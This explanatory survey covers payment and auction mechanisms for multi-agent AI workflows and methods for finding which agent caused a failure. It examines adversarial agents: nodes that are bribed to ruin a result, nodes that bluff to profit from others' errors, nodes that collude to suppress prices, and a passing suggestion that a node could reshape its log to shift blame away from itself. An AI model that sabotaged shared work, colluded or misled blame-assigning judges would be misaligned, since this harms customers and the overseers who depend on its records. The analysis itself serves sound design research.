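The economist Robin Hanson turned scoring rules into a payment rule for groups, called the *market scoring rule*. The operator posts an opening estimate, and any participant may replace it. Once the outcome is known, each participant receives the score of its new estimate minus the score of the one it replaced. Chen and Vaughan (2010) explain in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* that each participant in effect pays the previous participant's score, so the operator only has to cover the last participant's score.

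Under the logarithmic rule, a node that moves the probability of a true claim from p to p′ receives b ln(p′/p). If C lowers the probability of a true claim from 0.9 to 0.1, it loses b ln 9, or about 2.2b. If the claim is false, C earns the same amount. The move therefore has a positive expected profit only if C assigns the claim a probability below 0.5.

The operator can lose at most b ln N when the opening estimate treats all N possible outcomes as equally likely. With two outcomes and b = 100, that limit is 69. A participant's loss has no upper limit, and C loses 220 on its one bad move. A participant who lowers the estimate for a true claim from 0.9 to 0.01 loses 4.5b, and the rule forbids estimates of exactly zero because the loss could be infinite.

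Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, point out that under this scheme the operator owes participants who improve the estimate, and participants who worsen it owe the operator. Many markets avoid having participants owe money by selling them shares that pay 1 if a given outcome occurs. To push the claim from 0.9 to 0.1, C would buy about 4.4b shares in "false" for about 2.2b. If the claim is true, the shares are worthless, and C loses only the 2.2b it has already paid.

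### The Crowdsourced Learning Mechanism

Abernethy and Frongillo (2018), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, extend this idea from probabilities to whole models. They first published their Crowdsourced Learning Mechanism in 2011 as an alternative to contests such as the Netflix Prize, which paid 1 million dollars for a better film-rating predictor. Such contests encourage teams to hide their methods, and most of the losers' work goes to waste. In the mechanism, participants build on one another's work:

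1. The operator posts an opening hypothesis, such as the settings of a prediction model, and chooses a loss function L(w; X), which measures the error of hypothesis w on data X.
2. A participant proposes to replace the current hypothesis w with w′ and pays an amount up front as collateral.
3. The operator posts w′, and other participants can now propose changes to it.
4. When bidding closes, the operator reveals the test data X.
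5. Each participant gets its collateral back, plus any improvement it made or minus any damage.

The participant's profit is

L(w; X) − L(w′; X),

the error before its update minus the error after. A participant who knows how the test data will be distributed therefore does best by posting the hypothesis with the lowest expected error.

The payments *telescope*, meaning that the intermediate terms cancel. With three updates, the total is

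[L(w₀) − L(w₁)] + [L(w₁) − L(w₂)] + [L(w₂) − L(w₃)] = L(w₀) − L(w₃).

The operator pays only for the overall improvement from the first model to the last, however many times participants change it. If the final model is worse than the first, the participants together owe the operator money. The operator's largest possible loss equals the largest possible improvement on the first model, and the operator can scale the payments down to fit a budget.

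Without collateral, a participant that made the model worse could refuse to pay. Abernethy and Frongillo therefore require enough collateral to cover the worst loss on any possible test data, which can tie up a lot of money. In their regression example, the operator risks at most α/2, where α sets the stakes, and no single update can lose more than 2α. But under their formula, the collateral is 2α times the distance between the old and new hypotheses, so the largest permitted update requires 4α.

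The scale of the payments also determines who gains from the work. At full scale, the customer in the running example pays 90 for a result worth 90, and so gains nothing from the work and loses nothing if C destroys the result. At half scale, A earns 45 for a correct result and the customer keeps the other 45. C's fine also falls to 45, so the check saves C only 4.50 on average. Below four-ninths of full scale, the check saves C less than the 4 it costs.

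### Breaking and repairing the result

Under change payments, an owner who breaks the result with C and repairs it with D gets −90 + 90 = 0. Improvement pay with a zero floor would pay them 90. Because change payments telescope, an owner can't profit from a series of edits that returns the result to its starting point, however many nodes they use, as long as nobody else changes the result in between.

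Temporary damage still costs that owner nothing, because the final settlement ignores the loss to a customer who uses the result while it is broken. More frequent settlement could charge for this damage. Abernethy and Frongillo suggest a similar schedule, settling parts of a competition at intervals, to give participants faster feedback. Suppose a correct result is worth 9 a day for ten days, and settlement is daily. C breaks the result at the start of day 3, and D repairs it before day 4. C owes 9 a day from day 3 onwards and D earns 9 a day from day 4 onwards, so the owner of both loses 9.

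### Damage that the payments miss

A node may have reasons outside the reward scheme to destroy the result. If a competitor of the customer offers C 100 to ruin it, C can pay the fine of 90 and keep 10. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) reports that in experiments on price manipulation in prediction markets, some manipulators succeeded, while other markets resisted manipulation well.

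Paying a node for its change also requires a true outcome to score the change against. Abernethy and Frongillo show that the operator can ask for predictions on a large set of items and pay according to only a small sample with known answers. Participants don't know which items are in the sample, so they have a reason to do well on all of them.

Payments are harder to settle when the shared result determines which outcome anyone sees. Suppose the nodes estimate how likely each of two plans is to succeed, and C lowers the estimate for a good plan from 0.9 to 0.1. The customer picks the other plan, so nobody learns how the good one would have turned out, and C never pays. Wang and Pfeiffer describe a remedy in which the customer chooses at random, giving every plan some chance, and divides the payments by the probability of choosing the plan that was picked. If the good plan has a 5% chance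 of being chosen, C loses 44b instead of 2.2b whenever the customer tries it and it succeeds. This restores C's expected loss, but C must be able to pay 44b, and the customer must sometimes follow a plan that looks bad.

Credit also depends on the order in which nodes act. Suppose a program is worth 90 with a part from A and a part from B, but nothing with only one. Whoever delivers first gets 0 and the other gets 90, so each has a reason to wait. Under the Shapley value, each would get 45. Blame can be just as arbitrary. If C removes a safety test without breaking anything, and E then makes an error that the test would have caught, E loses the full 90.

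### Bluffing

Change payments can reward a node for misleading others and then correcting their mistakes. Suppose C introduces an error that lowers the value of the result from 90 to 60. B builds on the error in good faith and lowers the value to 0, and then D restores the original. C loses 30, B loses 60 and D earns 90. If C and D have the same owner, that owner makes 60, which is what B lost. The customer still pays 90 for a result worth 90, so nobody can tell from the total that anything went wrong.

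Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues study this problem in a logarithmic market where Alice moves first, Bob second and Alice again third. They define *bluffing* as betting against one's own information in order to profit from other traders' mistakes later. Whether it pays depends on how the traders' information is related:

- Alice and Bob may have separate evidence about a fact that is already settled. For example, they own products from the same batch, and each knows whether their own product broke. They are trying to estimate whether the manufacturer used good materials. Their evidence overlaps, so it is worth more to whoever uses it first, and honest betting is the only equilibrium.
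- Alice and Bob may instead hold independent pieces of information that together determine the answer, as voters do in an election. Each piece is then worth more once the other is known, and always betting honestly is not an equilibrium.

Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues illustrate bluffing with two coins. Alice and Bob each see one fair coin and bet on whether both landed heads. If Alice sees tails, she knows the claim is false and can earn 0.29b by moving the estimate from 0.25 straight to 0. She can instead pretend to have heads and raise it to 0.5, which loses her 0.41b. If Bob has heads, he then raises the estimate to 0.75, and Alice earns 1.39b by correcting it to 0. Bob has heads half the time, so bluffing also earns her 0.29b on average. If honesty and this bluff are her only options, there is an equilibrium in which she bluffs one time in three when she has tails. Bob allows for this,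 so he stops at 0.75 even though two heads would make the claim certain.

AI nodes that check the same answer resemble the product owners, while nodes that hold different parts of a program are more like the voters. But the reassuring result for product owners assumes that traders' errors are independent given the truth, and language models tend to make the same errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten language-model agents traded in a logarithmic market and tended to fail together on hard questions. The agents followed a fixed betting rule, so the experiment did not test whether they would bluff.

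Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues propose making later trades count for less. They prove that with two traders whose information is independent, this moves the estimate towards the fully informed one at an exponential rate. The discount would also penalize temporary damage. If C's edit counts in full and D's repair counts for 90%, an owner who breaks and repairs the result loses 9. But stopping the scheme that earned 60 at B's expense would require D's repair to count for less than a third as much as C's edit, so an honest repairer would lose more than two-thirds of its reward.

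### Reporting evidence instead of changing the estimate

Market scoring rules can also fail to combine what participants know. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (Conitzer, 2009) gives an example in which two agents each see a random bit and must estimate whether the bits match. Their two bits together determine the answer, but each agent's own bit leaves the probability at 0.5, so neither has a reason to move the estimate.

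In Conitzer's mechanisms, agents report their evidence and the mechanism calculates the probability from it. A coalition's value is the score of the estimate based on its members' evidence minus the score of the opening estimate. This makes forecasting a cooperative game, so the operator can pay for evidence using rules such as the Shapley value.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 have the same evidence, and agent 3 has different evidence. Either piece alone puts a true claim at 0.7, and both together put it at 0.9. With an opening estimate of 0.5 and a logarithmic score with b = 100, Conitzer's five rules pay:

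| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual: score for one's own evidence | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 100.9 |
| Marginal: change in score, in the order 1, 2, 3 | 33.6 | 0 | 25.1 | 58.8 |
| Shapley: average over all orders | 15.4 | 15.4 | 28.0 | 58.8 |
| Group: everyone gets the joint score | 58.8 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 176.3 |
| Pivotal: leave-one-out credit | 0 | 0 | 25.1 | 25.1 |

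The individual rule rewards the same evidence twice. Under the marginal and Shapley rules, the total reward exactly equals the value of the combined evidence. Under all five rules, an agent does best by reporting honestly if the others do too. Under the group and pivotal rules, this holds even if the agent already knows everyone else's evidence.

The rules differ more when an agent lies. Suppose agent 3 reports false evidence that lowers the joint estimate from 0.7 to 0.1. The pivotal rule charges agent 3 about 195 and the others nothing. The group rule charges all three 161, including the two honest agents.

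These mechanisms require knowing what every possible piece of evidence implies, which is rarely realistic. Conitzer suggests dividing the work between agents who report facts in ordinary language and agents who estimate how each fact changes the probability. A market scoring rule would pay the second group. The paper doesn't test this design.

### Wagers between language models

WALLA, the mechanism in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026), also prevents participants from overwriting one another. Each language model submits its own probabilities and a wager, and the operator averages the predictions, giving more weight to those with larger wagers. This works for multiple-choice answers and forecasts, but an operator can't average two versions of a program.

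Model i receives

w_i × (s_i − b_i − c·w_i),

where w_i is its wager, s_i is the score of its prediction and b_i is a baseline that depends only on the other models. The constant c makes large wagers increasingly expensive. The model can't influence its baseline, so stating its true belief is always its best choice. Its best wager is its expected advantage over the baseline divided by 2c, or zero if it expects to do worse.

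Luo and colleagues offer two baselines. The first is the average of the other models' scores, but it lets a model make a guaranteed profit when the others disagree. The second is the score of the models' average prediction, which removes the guaranteed profit but can pay a model more when a rival improves. With scores between 0 and 1 and c = ½, as in the experiments, the operator can lose at most 0.5 per question with either baseline, however many models take part.

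Suppose A gives the correct one of two answers a probability of 0.9, and C gives it 0.1. Their scores are 0.99 and 0.19. If each wagers 0.5, the joint probability is 0.5, A earns 0.275 and C loses 0.525. If C doubles its wager to 1, the joint probability falls to 0.37 and C loses 1.30. C can still spoil the joint answer, but it loses more by doing so. If C detects that A's estimate is better, it can wager nothing and lose nothing.

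Luo and colleagues tested WALLA on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They left the models unchanged and trained a small network for each one to choose its wagers, using only that model's internal state and past payouts. In one test, eight copies of Aloe, a medical model, answered biomedical questions, but only one copy, chosen at random each time, received the relevant abstract. WALLA's joint answers were 87.1% accurate, compared with 67.2% for a simple average. Aloe alone scored 87.6% when it always had the abstract, so including seven copies without it lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point.

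The gains were smaller when four different models answered without extra information. On MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, WALLA scored 81.2%, compared with 79.8% for the best single model. On MMLU it scored 86.8%, below the 87.2% that Gemma 2 scored alone.

Not all of the paper's results support its conclusion that WALLA matches centralised methods. On BayesX, an artificial forecasting test in which only one copy received the evidence, WALLA's error rose from 2.2 with four copies to 12.6 with twelve. The error of a centralised method that could read every model's internal state rose only from 1.3 to 1.8. A likely reason for WALLA's larger increase is that small wagers from many uninformed copies added up.

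The test most similar to a node destroying a correct result gave one model a relevant abstract and another an irrelevant one. The irrelevant abstract reduced accuracy only from 82.1% to 81.2%. No test included a model trying to mislead the others.

In theory, no model should expect to lose money, because it can always wager zero. All four models lost money on average on MMLU, though two of the losses were within the margin of error. Overconfidence is one possible cause. When the researchers corrected Gemma 2's confidence levels, its average loss on MedMCQA fell by about half. *MarketBench* (2026), which evaluates AI agents as market participants, also concludes that current agents don't know enough about their own abilities. Change payments have the same weakness, because a node that overestimates its edits will keep paying for damage done by edits it expected to help.

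## Does it help if a node must buy the result before changing it?

Making nodes buy the shared result before they change it helps if several nodes compete to buy it and each buyer can judge its quality. A node that pays 85 for a correct result and makes it worthless loses the 85, while earlier nodes keep their money. If only one node wants to buy, the price falls towards zero and much of this protection disappears.

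At each step, nodes bid for the current result. The winner pays the previous owner, changes the result and offers it for sale. The last owner delivers it to the customer, who pays what it is worth. Change payments require someone to measure the result before and after each edit, but here the buyers value it through their bids.

Suppose the job in the running example needs all three steps, so A can't deliver to the customer directly. A sells its result to B for 80, B sells it to C for 85, and the customer pays 90 for a correct final version. Leaving out the cost of the work, the nodes earn:

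| Case | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C passes the result on | 80 | 5 | 5 | – | 90 |
| Unrepaired | 80 | 5 | −85 | – | 0 |
| Repaired, only D can restore it | 80 | 5 | −85 | 90 | 90 |
| Repaired, several nodes can restore it | 80 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90 |

The budget balances in every case. Nobody has to collect a fine from C, because C paid B before it touched the result.

How much C loses when the result is repaired depends on which other nodes can repair it. If only D has a saved copy, D can buy the ruined version for almost nothing and keep the whole 90. If several nodes can restore the result for free, they bid the ruined version up to about 90 and C recovers its money. If the repair costs each of them 2, they bid up to 88, and C ends up 2 worse off than if it had passed the result on. That loss equals the cost of repairing its mistake. Change payments would charge C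 the full 90, however little the repair cost.

An owner of both C and D gains nothing extra by breaking the result and repairing it. Whatever D pays C stays with the owner, who spends 85 and receives 90, the same as if it had passed the result on.

### From the bucket brigade to the Hayek machine

The computer scientist John Holland described this kind of trading in 1985 as the *bucket brigade*, after the line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. Simple rules bid for the right to act, and each winner pays its bid to the previous winner. A reward that arrives only at the end gradually reaches the earlier rules. Once the last rule earns money, it can bid more in situations that lead to the reward, so the rule before it starts to earn too.

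Holland used the bucket brigade in *classifier systems*, which are collections of condition-action rules. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) reports that these systems never formed chains of rules that solved interesting problems. Many rules were active at once and usually shared the reward, so a rule could profit by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action had made things worse.

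Baum's alternative was the *Hayek machine*, an economy of small programs named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Baum and Durdanovic base it on three conditions:

- *Everything is owned.* The machine auctions the whole task to one agent at a time. Only that agent may change it, sell it or collect a reward for it.
- *Trades are voluntary.* An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because the owner pays itself.
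- *Money is conserved.* Whatever one agent pays, another receives.

If agents also make only profitable trades, a new agent can earn money only by increasing the total reward the system receives from outside. Agents that make bad trades go broke.

When a condition fails, an agent can profit from harm. Without ownership, C can collect part of a reward it did nothing to produce. If trades aren't voluntary, C can take A's result for less than it is worth, or demand money for leaving it alone. If money isn't conserved, agents can earn money without doing useful work. Baum and Durdanovic broke conservation in various ways, and the system learned to exploit any source of free money instead of solving the problems. When money leaked out too fast, the economy collapsed, leaving essentially random agents.

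The main test of the Hayek machine was Blocks World. The machine had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving other blocks between three stacks, and it earned a reward only if the whole copy was correct. Each agent in the machine was a short program with some money, and it could never bid more than it had. Rich agents created mutated copies of themselves, and the system removed agents that had lost their starting capital.

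The economy learned to solve almost all random problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high. Competing methods handled stacks of at most eight blocks. A neural network reached eight only on an easier version of the task, using a hand-written function that counted the correct blocks.

In a control experiment, Baum and Durdanovic drew the auction winner at random, with chances proportional to the bids, and left everything else unchanged. The economy never solved problems with more than six blocks, even with the counting function. Under this rule, an owner can't reliably refuse a low offer. If an honest node bids 85 for A's result and C bids 10, C wins 10 times in 95 and pays only 10. The size of the drop in performance is good evidence that the rules of sale matter, although the agents were evolved programs and did not plan their bids.

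Ownership did not prevent all damage. Bankruptcy removes a harmful agent only after it has done some harm, and newly created agents frequently caused failures while the economy was learning. These failures kept the economy's average reward below what it could have earned.

### Second-price auctions and cloned agents

Holland's rules bid in a *first-price auction*, where the winner pays its own bid, so each bidder has a reason to offer less than the result is worth to it. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a *second-price*, or *Vickrey*, *auction*, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Lowering a winning bid doesn't lower the price, so in a single auction each bidder does best by bidding what the result is worth to it.

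In a chain of sales, the value of a result depends on what the next winner bids for it. Suppose the seller receives the highest bid while the buyer pays only the second-highest. The winner can then bid far above the true value without paying more, and the inflated bid raises what earlier agents expect to earn. Chang and colleagues call this a *market bubble*. They tested it on a row of six positions with a reward only at the right-hand end. The agent that moved left learned to outbid the agent that moved right, although moving left undid the group's progress.

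Chang and colleagues solve this by including at least two copies of every agent. Copies value the result equally, so the two highest bids are the same and the buyer pays what the seller receives. They prove that such a society has an equilibrium in which every agent bids the full long-run value of its action. In that equilibrium, the winner of each auction is the agent a perfect central planner would choose.

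Without copies, an agent that values the right to act less than another can win it repeatedly. Suppose one agent values the right at 1 and bids 100, while another values it at 2 and bids 0. The first agent wins and pays the second agent's bid of 0. The second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither has a reason to change its bid. Adding a copy of each agent creates competitors with similar values, which makes such extreme bids risky.

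In the row experiment, the versions that conserved money passed the final reward back along the chain only when the agents had copies. Without copies, agents in these versions learned to bid very close to zero, and the society did not find the best route. Every agent in these experiments had one fixed action and learned only how much to bid, so the results show that a market can select useful agents. They do not show how an agent behaves if it can choose between preserving a result and destroying it.

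### When only one node wants to buy

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that cloning is hard to arrange in a market of independent owners. An agent with an exact copy must pay the full value of the result to win, so it makes no profit and has no reason to take part. No owner wants to create a competitor for its own agent, and owners will try to stop others from copying theirs. Gemp and colleagues therefore study agents with similar abilities but different costs, prompts or data.

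An agent that wins the auction at one step makes a profit of

U = r + P_in − P_out,

where P_out is the price it pays for the current result and P_in is the price it later receives for the changed result. The term r is any reward from the customer minus the cost of running the model. For the last agent, P_in is zero and r includes the customer's payment.

Suppose C spends 2 on its step and the customer pays 90 for a correct result. B's version is then worth 88 to C. A rival with costs of 5 values it at 85. Gemp and colleagues compare three types of auction, which would give these prices:

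| Auction | C pays, with a rival | B receives, with a rival | C pays, alone | B receives, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 85 | 88 | 0 | 88 |
| Credit-conserving second-price | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| First-price | about 85 | about 85 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

In the ordinary second-price auction, the platform has to pay the difference between what C pays and what B receives. The credit-conserving version avoids this by paying B only the second-highest bid. In a first-price auction, C learns to bid just enough to win.

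Gemp and colleagues tested the three auctions on an artificial translation network, where agents pass a text from one language to another and a finished job earns $1. With one agent for each pair of languages, many sellers had only one possible buyer. In the ordinary second-price auction, the platform paid up to $0.88 for a single sale. In the other two, the sole buyers paid almost nothing, so the agents selling to them could not cover their costs and went bankrupt. Each bankruptcy left other sellers with fewer buyers, until the market failed.

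Competition prevented the collapse of the first-price market. With two agents per language pair, the market kept working under two of the four bidding methods, and with four agents per pair it kept working under all four. The market also produced a route that cost 0.04 dollars and avoided a direct translation that alone cost 0.50 dollars.

Careless nodes also survive more easily when they have no rival bidder. If C pays 85 for each result, it earns 3 from each one it passes on correctly, so it loses money if it ruins more than about 3.3% of them. The GLM debate panel, which spoiled 3.9% of its correct answers, would make a small loss. If C is the only bidder and pays almost nothing, it can ruin 97% of the results and still make a profit.

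Even a sole bidder loses a sale at 90 if it ruins a correct result, so it still has a reason to be careful. C no longer has that reason if its own version has only one possible buyer, because it then receives almost nothing even for correct work unless the platform tops up the price. Without the top-up, a check that costs 4 is not worth making.

Competition also has to be reasonably reliable. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies single auctions for user requests, in which a strong agent may bid too low and lose to a weaker one. In the worst case, the auction achieves about 63% of the best possible value. This guarantee rises to about 82% if a second agent always values the job at half the average top value or more. If two agents reach 90% of that top value but only nine times in ten, the guarantee remains at 63%.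 It is about 74% with four such agents and about 84% with sixteen. Losses were much smaller in most of the paper's simulations.

### Markets of language models

Gemp and colleagues also ran markets of language models. They left the models unchanged and trained a separate small network to choose each agent's bids. In the News Market, agents answered questions about invented company scandals. The evidence was spread over four collections of documents, each with two competing agents. Sales agents wrote the final answers.

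| Method | Correct answers | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, Gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 48.4% | 0.035 cents |
| Market, Gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 73.4% | 0.102 cents |
| Single agent, Gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 78.8% | 1.060 cents |

The market nearly matched the stronger model at about a tenth of the cost. But the bidding method made a large difference, and a market trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, scored only 40.0%. The market also relied on a central model that rated how useful each agent would be at each step. Gemp and colleagues do not test a system that only follows those ratings, so it is unclear how much the auctions contribute. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several paragraphs, the market scored 85.0%, while a single agent using the same model scored 84.8% at about an eighth of the cost.

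Agents in the News Market added evidence to a growing file and did not overwrite each other's work, so Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, is a better test of whether a market protects a correct result. One agent proposes a solution. Agents called verifiers may then bid to check it, and others called refiners may next bid to replace it. At both stages they bid against a *submitter*, which hands in the current answer and ends the job, so a refiner must outbid the submitter to replace the answer.

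Suppose a correct answer is worth 90 and the current one has a 90% chance of being right, so submitting it is worth 81. A refiner whose version would be right 85% of the time can pay at most 76.5, so it should lose the auction. If the current answer has only a 50% chance of being right, submitting it is worth 45, and a refiner that can raise the chance to 70% can pay up to 63.

| Method | Correct answers | Refinements per problem |
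|---|---|---|
| First solution | 69.17% | 0 |
| Always refine once | 70.54% | 1 |
| Always refine twice | 71.80% | 2 |
| A prompted model decides | 72.59% | 0.24 |
| Auction | 74.83% | 0.28 |

The auction scored 3 points higher than refining every answer twice, with about a seventh as many refinements. Leaving good answers alone probably helped, but Gemp and colleagues do not count how many correct answers each method spoiled. The refiners' instructions also protected correct work, since they included a warning that reviewers make mistakes and a direction to keep a solution that was already right.

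The option to submit a result instead of selling it can also limit the single-buyer problem. An owner who can earn 81 by submitting a finished answer won't sell it to a lone refiner for almost nothing. This doesn't help with unfinished work, such as a Spanish draft for a customer who needs English.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) returns to Baum's method of letting agents with bad bids go bankrupt. All the agents use the same language model with different prompts, and each agent keeps the same bid from its first auction onward. Successful agents produce variations of their prompts, and the system replaces bankrupt agents with new ones, some with prompts rewritten to correct past failures.

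On a set of mathematics problems, the best run raised the score of a group of restricted Llama-3.1-8B agents from 15.9% to 57.0%, but the average result was 43.9%, below the 51.9% of a single unrestricted agent. On a 20-question financial research test, the market averaged 52.5% and a single agent scored 45.0%. Removing the auctions lowered the market's average to 48.0%, a difference of less than one correct answer, while removing the new agents based on past failures lowered it to 26.0%. Most of the benefit seems to have come from replacing bad prompts.

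### Bad work that the next buyer can't recognise

Making a node buy the result punishes it for destroying a correct answer only if the next buyer can see the damage. Suppose C comes before B in the chain and replaces A's correct answer with a convincing wrong one. B buys the wrong answer for 85, and the customer rejects it. C still makes its usual profit, and B loses 85 because of C's mistake.

B now has a reason to inspect what it buys, but an inspection that costs 4 would take most of its margin of 5. If every node has to repeat the inspection, the total cost grows with the length of the chain. If buyers can't inspect results and know that one in ten is wrong, they will pay at most 81 for a result that would be worth 90 if correct. Accurate nodes then receive less because of other nodes' mistakes.

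*MarketBench* found that agents often misjudge their own abilities. A node that overestimates its work will bid too much and may win results it is likely to spoil. Gemp and colleagues reduce this problem by training bids on past profits, but a node still has to lose money before it learns. Their central model could also mislead every bidder at once if it rated the wrong node highly.

The final judgement matters most, because every earlier price depends on it. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that customers could rate responses, or that an escrow could release payment when code passes its tests, but C's wrong version could still get a good rating or pass the tests.

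### Buyers who gain from the damage

As with change payments, a node may accept the loss if it has something to gain outside the market. If a competitor of the customer again offers C 100 to ruin the result, C pays 85 for the result, spends 2 on the work and keeps 13. It would keep 3 if it passed the result on.

The auction can make this more likely. With the bribe, C can afford to bid up to 98, while no honest node with the same costs can bid more than 88, so C will win. B has no financial reason to refuse the higher price. Trivedi and colleagues exclude outside gains from their analysis, such as those of a winning agent that places an advertisement in its response.

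A bankruptcy rule limits how long such a node can continue, unless the outside money enters its account. Qi and colleagues prove that their market eventually removes any agent that consistently bids more than it earns back. The number of results the agent can ruin before then depends on the price. If it starts with 200 and pays 85 for each result, its third purchase takes its balance below zero, so it can ruin three. At a price of 1, it can ruin 201.

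New agents are a particular risk in Qi and colleagues' system. It gives each one some money and sets its bid just above the highest competing bid, so the agent wins the first auction it enters. This ensures the system tries new ideas. But in an open market, an owner could keep registering new nodes and use the free money to ruin results. When an agent goes bankrupt during training, the system restores the other agents' balances and runs the task again. An operator can't do that once a customer has relied on the wrong answer.

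Nodes can also collude to keep prices low. If C and its only rival agree that just one of them will bid, the price falls from 85 to almost zero, as if C were the only buyer. Qi and colleagues show that payments within a colluding group cancel out, so bankruptcy removes the group only if it loses money trading with outsiders. Otherwise, the group can survive and may even become a monopoly. Qi and colleagues did not test this with deliberately harmful agents, and Gemp and colleagues leave malicious bidding and collusion to future work.

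### Buying the work or being hired to do it

Some agent markets hire contractors instead of selling them the result. *Markets, Not Planners* (2026), by Xiao Liu and colleagues, uses reverse auctions, in which contractors bid to do a job and can subcontract parts of it. According to Gemp and colleagues, a central model in this design estimates what the work is worth, and the contractors estimate only their own costs. Bidding is easier because a contractor doesn't have to predict what later nodes will pay.

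But a contractor puts less of its own money at risk. If C charges 7 for a step that costs it 2, it can lose at most that 2 by ruining A's result, unless the contract adds a penalty. Under the resale scheme, C would also lose the 85 it paid. A poster by Li, Li and colleagues describes a similar market in which language models choose contractors by weighing price against reputation. C can lose future jobs if it gets a bad reputation, unless it returns under a new name.

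Subcontracting can still make one node responsible for the whole loss. Suppose a main contractor pays A, B and C fixed fees and receives 90 only if the final result is correct. If C ruins the result, the main contractor loses the 90. This gives it a reason to choose subcontractors carefully and check their work, but to replace the right one, it needs to know which caused the damage.

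## How can the system tell which node did the damage?

An operator can try to identify the node that did the damage by reading the job's full log or by having other nodes repeat the suspect steps. On the standard test, the best log-reading method identifies the right agent in 72% of failures and the exact step in 53%. Repeating steps can give a clearer answer, but only if each step has one right output and the nodes that repeat it don't share the same mistake. When nobody can check the answer, some systems pay nodes for agreeing with the majority, which can lead them to fine the only node that was right.

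### Why the final result doesn't identify the cause

The node that delivers a wrong result may only have passed on another node's mistake, so blaming the last node can punish honest work.

An error can also pass through several steps that work correctly. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a table that correctly listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. A second agent left that film out when it compared the rankings, and a later step repeated the wrong count, reporting five shared films instead of six. The comparison alone caused the failure.

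The damage often becomes visible long after the error that caused it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude annotate 95 failed runs. Half of the errors entered in the first 18% of the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. If nodes receive a fee after each step, most of them will have been paid before the failure is visible. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. It is therefore debatable whether only the node that made the error should pay, or whether the nodes that ignored the evidence should pay too.

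### Reading the whole log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether language models can assign blame from a log. It contains logs of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of the logs, 126 are short and come from automatically generated teams. The other 58 are mostly longer, with up to 130 steps, and come from a hand-built system called Magentic-One.

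For each log, a judge model must identify the responsible agent and the *decisive error*. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. If a payment rule used this convention and C and then E both replaced a correct result, only C would be held responsible, although E would have ruined the result anyway.

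| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once (2025) | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| *CoLFA*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| *DeFA*, GLM-5.2 (2026) | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The first three rows give the short and long logs equal weight as groups, while the last two count every log equally. The headline scores in 2025 were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. These came from different methods, and the step score was barely better than guessing. The later methods help the judge follow an error through the log. Deng and colleagues first map which steps used which earlier results, then trace suspicious steps forwards and backwards. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and selects the steps that contributed to it.

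Finding the step that caused a failure is still difficult in long logs. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a method using Claude Opus 5 found the exact step in 55.2% of the short logs but only 29.3% of the Magentic-One logs. Luo, Ling and Fang also tested nine methods on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failures with an average of 156 steps, and the best method found the exact step in 23.6% of cases. The judges had the correct answers to the tasks on Who&When but not on LongRCA, which may explain part of the drop. An operator investigating a failed job often won't have the correct answer either.

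Scores on artificial failures can be misleadingly high. The benchmark Who&When Pro starts from successful runs and injects one error into each. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the cases where the injected error made the run fail. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact faulty step in 90.9% of these failures, but in only 27.1% of the natural failures in another benchmark, TraceElephant. It had far fewer natural failures to train on (218 in all, compared with 6,257 artificial ones), so the kind of error may not be the only reason for the difference.

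Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in one system in Who&When Pro, the agent's recorded reasoning stops right after the injected error. Picking the last step with any reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7% of the time, regardless of what the reasoning says. Judges trained on this data scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. A node that knew judges relied on such a pattern could try to shift the blame by changing how it writes its log.

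Even the human labels are uncertain. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling Who&When, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then submitted an answer that no agent wrote. In 21 of these runs, the experts had blamed an agent other than the coordinator. That agent may have made a real mistake earlier, but fining it for the whole loss would ignore the platform's part in the failure.

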